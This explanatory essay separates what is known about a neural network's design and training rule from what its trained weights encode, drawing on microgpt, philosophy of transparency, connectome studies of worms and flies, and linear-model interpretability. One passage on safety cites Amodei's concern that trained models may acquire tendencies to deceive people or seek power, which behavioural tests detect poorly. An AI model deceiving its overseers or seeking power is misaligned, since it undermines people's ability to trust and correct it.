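# Knowing a Model's Algorithmic Form and Knowing What Its Weights Encode

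## What is a model's algorithmic form, and what do its weights add?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It might turn the pixels of a photograph into the name of an animal, or the words of an unfinished sentence into a probability for each possible next word. Engineers write down the operations that the function performs, but a training program sets most of the numbers that those operations use, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples. Knowledge of a network therefore has two parts, and a person can have one without the other. The network's *algorithmic form* is the operations it performs, the objective of its training and the rule by which it learns. Its *learned content* is the patterns, facts, computations and goals that the trained numbers encode. The people who build large AI systems usually know all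 of the form but only a little of the content.

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and its architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that uses them. Most architectures consist of many small units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, and the result becomes an input to other units. A forward pass is one run of the whole computation from input to output, with the weights fixed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an architecture as a set of networks that share a structure and differ only in their weights. Specifying one network in the set therefore requires giving its weights as well as its architecture.

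Training picks the member. It needs an objective, usually a loss: a number that is high when the outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering it. For each weight w, the program works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this for every weight at once, thousands or millions of times.

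Training gives a model features and representations. A feature is a property of the input that the model measures or represents internally, and a representation is the pattern of internal values that carries it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from early research on image models. Researchers found a neuron that responded to cars, and traced part of its input to neurons that responded to wheels in the place where a car's wheels would be, though no engineer had programmed them to.

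### One unit, three functions

The smallest useful example is a unit with three adjustable numbers, w₁, w₂ and b. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds the threshold b, and 0 otherwise. (The threshold counts as a weight here, since training can adjust it too.) This rule is the unit's complete algorithmic form, but what the unit computes also depends on the values of the three weights.

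| x₁ | x₂ | weights (1, 1), b = 1.5 | weights (1, 1), b = 0.5 | weights (1, −1), b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | | AND | OR | first but not second |

Someone who knew the formula and could prove theorems about it would still not know which of these columns described the unit on the table.

That person can still work out from the formula that no choice of weights makes the unit compute "one or the other but not both". That function would need w₁ > b and w₂ > b, so that either input alone switches the unit on, and b ≥ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2b, which is at least b, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. The form therefore determines which functions the unit can compute, and the weights determine which of them it does compute. The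 weights are also distinct from the content they encode, since (2, 2) with b = 3 computes AND, as does (1, 1) with b = 1.5.

### From three weights to trillions

The form of a language model is longer than this but still short. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *microgpt*, a Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots, without any outside library. Its opening comment reads, "This file is the complete algorithm." The program takes a list of first names and learns to produce new ones letter by letter. Its vocabulary is the 26 letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next symbol, so a model that gave all 27 symbols equal probability would score ln 27, or about 3.3. Training runs for 1,000 steps, with one name per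 step, using a refined version of gradient descent.

With these settings the model has 4,192 weights, all of which start as random numbers. The list holds 32,033 names, according to *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a course page built around the program. A fixed random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the names. The file and the list therefore make up a full training recipe: algorithmic form, training data and starting weights. But no line of the code specifies which letters tend to follow which in a name. The weights hold no knowledge when the program creates them, although a comment there describes their purpose as storing the model's knowledge. In the discussion under Karpathy's file, one user reports replacing the names with emoji and getting short emoji stories from the same architecture, with about as many weights.

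Commercial models show the same division at a larger scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists 1.6 trillion weights for the larger version of its V4 model, which uses 49 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, roughly 670 million times as many as microgpt. Karpathy writes in his file that everything beyond it is "just efficiency". That is a little too strong for these systems, because Moonshot advertises changes of form, including new mechanisms for attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and for passing values between layers. An engineer can still explain these changes in a technical report, which would be impossible to do for each of 2.8 trillion weights.

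### What "seeing inside" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone can see inside a neural network are often talking about different things. Some mean that the weights can be read, which is true of many models. For example, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot had put that model's weights online for anyone to run. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection and a computer can work with all of them. But having the weights does not even mean having the training recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for.

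Others mean that they know the operations. *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, praised microgpt as a way past the "black box" narrative about language models. The praise is fair for the operations, since a patient reader can follow every one of them, but that reader could finish the file without learning anything about what a trained model has picked up from its data.

Researchers who call models opaque usually mean the learned content. Budding (2025) writes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that nobody can simply look inside a language model to determine how it works. This is compatible with the weights being stored on a disk and the architecture being described in a textbook. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made the point to Lawfare by contrasting models with ordinary software, where an engineer wrote each line, so anyone who wonders why the program did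 something can step through the code and find the line responsible.

Batson's contrast makes ordinary software seem somewhat more transparent than it is. Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency, and conventional programs can lack any of them. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. Climate models often fall short of it because programmers have patched them for years with local fixes not motivated by theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey did not discover coding errors that their field had missed until they ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including its hardware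 and its data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program would not reveal this.

For the little AND unit, all three are easy to get. The unit computes AND (functional). It does so because its threshold of 1.5 is more than either input supplies alone and less than both supply together (structural). On this occasion, both inputs were 1 and the chip added them correctly (run).

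Creel argues that in larger systems each form can be present without the others, and that a full record of the steps may not reveal the algorithm. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine every step. At one multiplication a second, a person following DeepSeek's V4 through a single token would need more than 1,500 years. But even if a network is small enough to trace, Creel points out, the trace doesn't make clear how much each neuron contributed to the result or why the network got the answer right.

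Creel's scheme borrows from David Marr, a vision scientist who proposed studying any information-processing system at several levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's levels directly to language models and locates the realisation of a model's solutions in its weights and units. This usefully corrects the picture of a program and its code, because a language model's code realises the training procedure and the forward pass. Any procedure the model has learned for, say, adding two numbers is realised in the weights and can't be found by reading the code.

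### Two procedures under one name

"The algorithm" of a trained network is thus an ambiguous phrase. Creel notes in passing that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and that computer scientists want transparency about both. (Zachary Lipton, whose work Creel discusses, keeps the term "algorithmic transparency" for the learning algorithm alone.)

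A classic rule for training the threshold unit starts with both weights and the threshold at 0 and cycles through the four input pairs in the order of the table. Let e be the correct output minus the actual one. After each wrong answer, the rule adds e·x₁ to w₁ and e·x₂ to w₂, and subtracts e from b. With the correct outputs for OR, the changes stop at weights (1, 1) and b = 0. With those for AND, they stop at (2, 1) and b = 2. The same training rule produces two different procedures, so a person who knows only the rule cannot tell which of them a given unit runs.

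Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, draw this distinction for deep networks. They hold that the procedure for training a network is both functionally and structurally transparent. Textbooks give its equations, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves. Duede and Davey argue that the trained network is transparent in neither sense, because in general nobody can state the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.

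Duede and Davey use the four-colour theorem as a comparison. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a supercomputer check them, which took more than a month. No human can survey the resulting proof, but Appel and Haken understood exactly what the machine was doing at each stage, because it worked through the cases as they would have done by hand. Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a network on graphs whose colourability is already known. The network makes no mistakes on new test graphs, and in about a minute it classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's as four-colourable. An observer might be able to tell which graph the network was processing, but not how it was classifying that graph. The length of the computations cannot explain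 this difference, because Appel and Haken understood the one that took over a month.

Even training is not transparent in every sense. Stein and Raidl point out that a researcher can know the update rule and see every weight at every step without understanding why the weights evolve as they do. They call this learning opacity. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The people who ran the training knew the update rule, but the outcome still surprised them. The philosophers Florian Boge and Anders Søgaard have described related kinds of opacity.

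Some claims about a model's safety follow from its form. Microgpt carries nothing over from one generated name to the next, because the code clears the stored values before each name, and no setting of the weights could change that. Every string of up to sixteen letters also has some chance of appearing, because the code's last operation never assigns a probability of exactly zero. How likely microgpt is to print a particular insult depends on the weights. Amodei's worries about large models also concern what depends on the weights. Amodei writes that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms that emerge from these may include a tendency to deceive people or to seek power. Tests of behaviour are weak evidence about deception in particular, for the same reason that asking people whether they are terrorists is a weak way to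 find terrorists. The knowledge needed to support a claim that a model is safe or dangerous therefore depends on the claim. It may be knowledge of the values of the weights, the operations and the training procedure, the record of a particular run, or an understanding of what the model has learned.

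## What has neuroscience learned from circuits whose wiring or learning rule is known?

Unlike an engineer who trains a network, neuroscientists have no file that specifies how a brain learns, and they cannot measure the strength of every connection in a human brain. However, they have mapped nearly every connection in a few small animals, and they have tested their methods on a machine whose every part they know. These cases show how much knowing a circuit's wiring or learning rule helps explain what the circuit does.

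### Short code and long weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) applied the engineer's position to brains. They began by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training gives it millions of weights, and its engineers cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording use compression to extend the argument to brains. They argue that, at least so far, people have understood only systems they could describe compactly. Engineers can teach a short description, vary it and apply it to new problems. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) also links understanding to compression, drawing on work in information theory and machine learning showing that any model that predicts data can also compress them.

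In tic-tac-toe there are 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible Go games above 10^(10^48), or at 10^1600 if players choose among 100 moves for 800 turns. A piece of knowledge that excluded half of the larger number would lower its exponent, 10^48, by only about 0.3. (The formula in the paper takes the 0.3 off the 48 instead, which gives the square root of the number of games and not half of it, but the point survives.)

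A large number of possible games does not by itself rule out a short recipe for good play. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The heaps can be any size, but the winning method is short. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and removes objects so that every column has an even number of ones. Better evidence that Go lacks a short recipe is that people have long tried to put good play into instruction books and have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small set of rules, the ones left out still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

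Researchers can shrink an image-recognition network, for example by training a small one to imitate it. As of 2019, they could not readily get a network for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs to sort into categories, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording note a possible exception, and they add that even the shrunken networks mean nothing to a human reader. They attribute the difficulty to the world, which contains many facts that no general principle would yield. For example, an adult knows what balloons consist of, who tends to hold them and that a famous song features red ones.

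On this view the innate part of a brain should be much easier to describe, since the human genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. But the paper puts what people know about their own language at only somewhat more than one megabyte. For objects, it gives about 30,000 categories, with anything from a few bytes to megabytes known about each, for a total between roughly 100 kilobytes and tens of gigabytes. The argument that experience supplies most of the information therefore depends on the genome being highly redundant and mostly irrelevant to brains, as Lillicrap and Kording say it is.

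Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact model could do what the brain does in any domain where the environment itself has no compact description. Many neuroscientists hope for a level of description between the learning rule and the full list of connections, like the one physicists have for a gas, where temperature and pressure predict a great deal without a list of every atom's state. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and may carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. They accept that rough intermediate models can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements.

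They advise studying how the brain learns to work. Someone mapping connections, for example, would focus more on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and less on exactly which neurons connect. One of their supporting arguments is that an architecture and its weights are of little use beyond the task the network already does, whereas the learning rule and the loss help engineers build the next system. That argument is weaker now that developers routinely adapt released weights to new tasks.

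Richards and colleagues (2019) built a research programme on this view in *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience*, which Lillicrap and Kording co-wrote. The programme is to describe a circuit by its objective, learning rule and architecture, and to test candidate descriptions against data. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* illustrates this approach. It combined simple learning rules with features taken from image networks and compared the resulting models with people learning to recognise objects. However, according to *Beyond the reducing valve*, a large comparison found that quite different architectures and objectives predict the brain's visual responses about equally well. Researchers therefore cannot tell from recordings of those responses which objective or architecture the brain uses.

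Researchers also disagree about what a successful match between a network and the brain would explain. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues place Lillicrap and Kording among those who think a network can explain part of the brain even though nobody understands the whole network. Colaço and colleagues point out that a person may fail to understand either the model itself or how it corresponds to the brain. Knowing the training code helps a person understand the model, but not how it corresponds to the brain.

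### A processor with every transistor on record

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a thought experiment about how neuroscientists would extract understanding from recordings of an entire circuit's connections, activity and plasticity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand.

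Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator can use that diagram to reproduce the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

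Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what fails when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time into its "on" state and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

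(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip's transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and none specialises in a game, even though by the usual logic some of the 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors.

Other standard methods gave results that looked like real neuroscience and were about as misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted directly helped set it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, though the chip physically has only one. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as storing a value. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly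 identified some links and missed others. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

None of these findings explains the chip as well as what an electrical engineering student learns, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers, and repeats. Jonas and Kording had every connection and every voltage, so more data would not have helped, but they suggest that better theories would have. For example, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

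The content of the games is in the program on the cartridge, which the chip reads one instruction at a time, so studying the wiring alone could not have revealed anything about Donkey Kong. The 6502 does have a compact description, because a small team of engineers designed it, but the experiment's methods did not find it. The failure of similar methods on a trained network is therefore poor evidence that no compact description exists.

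It is uncertain how much of this carries over to brains. Jonas and Kording used only the start-up phase of three games and could not control which instructions the chip ran. They acknowledge that destroying a single neuron in a worm or a fly can markedly change behaviour, which makes lesions more informative in simple animals.

### A worm's wiring and its signals

The most mature connectome, or complete wiring diagram, is that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify the same ones in every individual. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the connections are also much the same from worm to worm, and a wiring diagram is probably necessary but may not be sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

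In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the effect of one neuron on another. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated a single neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Directly wired pairs were more likely to show an effect, but the researchers established that a large fraction of them had none.

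A signal can also travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network from its wiring diagram and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The predictions were worse than using the average response for every pair (an R² below zero). When they then fitted the strength and sign (excitatory or inhibitory) of each existing connection to the measurements, the predictions improved but remained poor.

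This could not happen in an artificial network, because the right weights would give a perfect match. The worm's neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to other cells with suitable receptors. The diagram predicted the signals somewhat better in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons in which one affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of these wireless links, which form a dense network of their own.

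The worms in the experiment were immobilised and came from a strain less active than normal, and the simulation relied on timing assumptions that may be wrong. But the finding that some wired pairs showed no effect does not depend on any simulation. The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. The worm can still be modelled. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons behind forward and backward crawling.

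### One rhythm from many settings

A wiring diagram also does not specify the electrical properties of the neurons. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections in a model of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They found that very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm, a phenomenon neuroscientists call degeneracy.

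*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) explains that even in a single neuron, different densities of ion channels, the pores that carry current across the cell's membrane, can produce similar patterns of electrical pulses. A recording of the pulses therefore does not show which densities produced them. This matters because drugs may act on those channels.

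The hidden differences appear when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with different settings but the same normal behaviour respond in variable and unpredictable ways to the same disturbance. Similarly, the threshold unit computes AND with weights (1, 1) and b = 1.5, and also with weights (2, 2) and b = 3, so no test under those conditions can tell the two versions apart. Lowering each threshold by 1 makes the first compute OR, while the second still computes AND.

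### What the fly's wiring predicts

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can reveal function. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network that copies the fly's motion-detecting circuits. Each of its 45,669 neurons corresponds to a real one, and two neurons connect only if their real counterparts do. The network has 1,513,231 connections, but the researchers gave all cells of one type the same properties and took relative connection strengths from the number of synapses, so training had to set only 734 numbers. They trained the network to detect motion in video, without any recordings from flies.

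The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, focused on the ten that performed the task best, and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or to dimming for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known from experiments. They also identified T4 and T5, the first cells in the fly's visual pathway that respond to the direction of motion.

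Both the wiring and the task contributed to the accuracy of the predictions. Models with the real wiring but random values for the remaining parameters still predicted responses to brightening and dimming correctly, but did poorly on direction. Models trained with only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, made poor predictions overall. The wiring also included the sign of each connection, which came from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. Without the signs, the model could not accurately predict responses to brightening and dimming.

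The wiring and the task together still did not determine how every cell type responded. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so models with the preference reversed were less than half a per cent worse at the task than models with the correct one. Measuring T4c's preference was enough to resolve much of this ambiguity, because the models that matched it also gave the right responses in two of the cell types that feed T4c.

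Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of circuits whose wiring is known. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that had the same connections but different cell properties. The connections often did not determine the activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to the abstract of a talk on the work listed by World Wide (2024).

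Lappalainen and colleagues found that wiring predicts neural activity much better when connections are sparse. They generated artificial networks that classify handwritten digits and tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from the connections and the task. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. When noisy estimates of connection strength were added, it was above 0.9 at every density. In most artificial networks, each unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so nearly all the information about any particular unit is in the weights rather than the wiring diagram.

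In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) reasoned directly from the fly's wiring, without training. Seung predicted that six cell types detect the local orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognising form. Experimenters can check this specific claim about features. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* is more cautious, and holds that researchers still need to perturb neurons to find out how effectively signals spread across the brain.

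It is also unclear whether biological wiring makes a network learn better. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the fly model with a randomly wired version. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. But both networks had started from values already trained on the fly's wiring, and when both started from the same random values, the gap vanished. This evidence is weak because training never went beyond ten steps, and it concerns learning speed, not the prediction of neural activity. By contrast, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks whose starting weights followed measured wiring in the mouse visual cortex beat unconstrained ones on decision tasks.

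### Where a connectome falls between form and content

It is tempting to treat a connectome as the brain's architecture and everything else as its weights. The match is looser than that.

| Artificial network | Nearest counterpart in a brain | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Large-scale anatomy, cell types, recurring circuit patterns | Experience can change which neurons connect |
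| Learning rule | The ways in which synapses change with use | Researchers know only parts of it |
| Objective | A task that researchers assume, such as detecting motion | An animal does many things, and nobody wrote the objective down |
| Weights | Strengths and signs of synapses, properties of cells | Neuropeptides carry signals outside the synapses |
| Training data | The animal's experience | Evolution has also shaped the wiring |

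A connectome covers parts of several rows. It records a circuit's layout, but it also shows how many synapses join two neurons, which is a rough measure of the connection's strength. In an artificial network, that strength would count as a weight. Lillicrap and Kording think that the exact connections between neurons are probably learned. If so, a connectome of an adult mammal would contain some of what the animal had learned, mixed with anatomy that its genes specified.

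In worms and flies the wiring is much more regular and probably owes less to experience, but it can still encode facts about the world. The fly's motion detectors suit the way images move across an eye, even if no individual fly had to learn this. Lillicrap and Kording equate a brain's principles with nature and its parameters with nurture, but the fly does not fit this division neatly because it inherits something very like trained weights. When Lappalainen and colleagues used a wiring diagram to predict what cells detect, the diagram already contained part of the content, so they did not derive content from form alone.

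The fly results are also compatible with the main argument of Lillicrap and Kording, who expect compact models to succeed where the relevant part of the world is simple. Their example is the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and detecting motion is closer to that reflex than to knowing about balloons.

### Could learned content be compressed after all?

Information theorists measure how compressible something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, the weights of some Go networks are highly compressible. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without human games. In principle, its training code, the rules of Go and a record of its random choices are enough to regenerate its weights, and a short random-number program could supply the choices. But this description doesn't help explain a move, because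 the only way to use it is to train the network again. The claim that learned content cannot be compressed is plausible only for descriptions that people could use without repeating the training.

Lillicrap and Kording indicate what would refute the claim. They write that, with a good enough intermediate language, programmers could build a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without a learning procedure. To count as a refutation, the program would have to be far shorter than the weights it replaced and could not simply copy numbers out of a trained network. Because of degeneracy, it would also have to match the original on unfamiliar inputs and after the same disturbances, as well as on the usual test. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for one part of a system, which is to describe it well enough that an engineer could build a working replacement. Researchers can use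 this standard to test the claim one component at a time.

They could also test the claim by measuring performance as a description gets longer. If the rules behind a skill are heavy-tailed, performance should rise slowly, with no point at which a few more rules bring it to full performance. A short, readable description that came close to full performance would refute the claim for that skill. The 100,000-parameter limit for ImageNet is only indirect evidence, because it measures the number of parameters rather than the number of ideas a person could follow, and it reflects the techniques of 2019. Researchers have since recovered readable procedures from parts of some trained networks, but nobody has done this for an entire large network.

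The answer may differ for facts and procedures. No theory will shorten the list of things people know about balloons, but the method by which a brain or a network stores and retrieves such facts could still be simple, just as the 6502's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions is the same for every game. Lillicrap and Kording's case is strong for facts, but for procedures it relies largely on the failure of existing methods to find a compact account. Those methods also failed on the 6502, which has one.

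## Is a linear model readable when its features are not?

Brains and large networks have complicated forms, so their opacity might seem to come from the complexity. A linear model has about the simplest form there is:

y = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

The function φ (phi) turns the input x into a list of n features, and the output y is their weighted sum.

We know very little about what a model of this form computes until φ is specified. For example, no choice of weights lets a threshold unit compute "one or the other but not both" from x₁ and x₂ alone. But if φ supplies a third feature, the product x₁x₂, the unit can compute it with weights of (1, 1, −2) and a threshold of 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the unit stays off. Every function is linear in some set of features, because φ could consist of a single feature that equals the function's output,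 with a weight of 1.

An engineer may choose the features φ by hand, or a kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are) may define them implicitly. In a neural network, the last layer is usually a linear model, and the layers below it learn to compute the features during training. The same short formula therefore describes both a risk score that fits on an index card and the last layer of a large language model.

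### Three kinds of transparency

Many researchers hold that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Zachary Lipton questioned this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for data that nobody has collected yet. (Strictly, the proof needs features that don't duplicate one another, or a penalty on large weights.)

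Lipton accepts that linear models are algorithmically transparent but argues that they can lose the other two kinds of transparency. Nobody can work through a prediction with a hundred thousand features by hand in a reasonable time, and a compact neural network may then be easier to follow. People can disagree about what time is reasonable, but human capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

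Decomposability fails when the features are obscure, for example because they are anonymous or heavily processed. Linear models often need such features to compete with deep networks. Lipton and colleagues found in one case, using clinical records, that linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by losing decomposability. Deep networks usually start from raw inputs such as pixels or words, which at least have plain meanings.

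Even a plainly named feature can have a misleading weight. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination lowers everyone's risk by 10 percentage points, but older people are both more at risk and more likely to get vaccinated.

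| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people with flu | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Younger people with flu | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Everyone with flu | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

In a linear model that includes age, vaccination has a weight of −10 points. Without age, the weight is +5, even though the vaccination feature has the same name and the same values in both models.

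A weight can also reflect the data accurately and still be dangerous to act on. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently might have withdrawn the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive.

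### A large weight on a channel with no signal

Brain-imaging researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then assume the regions with large weights are the ones involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses a two-input model to show how this can go wrong.

One channel records the signal of interest plus strong noise, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = signal + noise. The other records only the noise, so x₂ = noise. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves the signal. With a signal of 2 and noise of 5, the channels read 7 and 5, and the output is 2. The output is still 2 if the noise rises to 9. The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no information about the signal.

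The weight on an uninformative channel can even be larger than the weight on an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two conditions differ only in the average value of x₁, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Alone, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and x₂ has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving x₂ twice the weight of x₁. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the target in place.

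Haufe and colleagues call these classifiers backward models, because they work back from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal produced the measurements, and its weights do indicate where the signal is. For linear models there is a way to convert one into the other, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data (a table of how much each pair of channels varies together). Suppose that the signal and the noise vary independently, with variances S and N. The covariance matrix then has rows (S + N, N) and (N, N), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives:

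(S + N − N, N − N) = (S, 0)

The result is correctly positive for x₁ and zero for x₂, but calculating it requires the covariance of the data, which the weights do not contain. Even with two weights and two named inputs, a person cannot tell from the model alone which input carries the signal.

The weights still describe the model accurately, since it does subtract x₂, and someone who only wants to predict its output needs nothing more. But a weight is not reliable evidence of what a channel measures. Weights also depend on how an engineer divides up the information. If the engineer replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂ and keeps x₂ as it was, the best weights become (1, 0). The weight on x₂ has gone from −1 to 0, although x₂ and the output are unchanged. Haufe and colleagues constructed these examples to show that the problem can occur, so the examples don't show how common it is in real recordings.

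### What labels contribute

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that models built from logic or probability look readable mainly because people have labelled their parts. Wentworth's example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

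The mathematics of the diagram does not depend on the labels. The same structure could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the calculations would be the same, but a reader would have little idea what the model was about.

Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check whether it tracks trees, just as they would with an unlabelled neuron. Wentworth even thinks it is somewhat lucky that deep learning succeeded, because unlabelled parts don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

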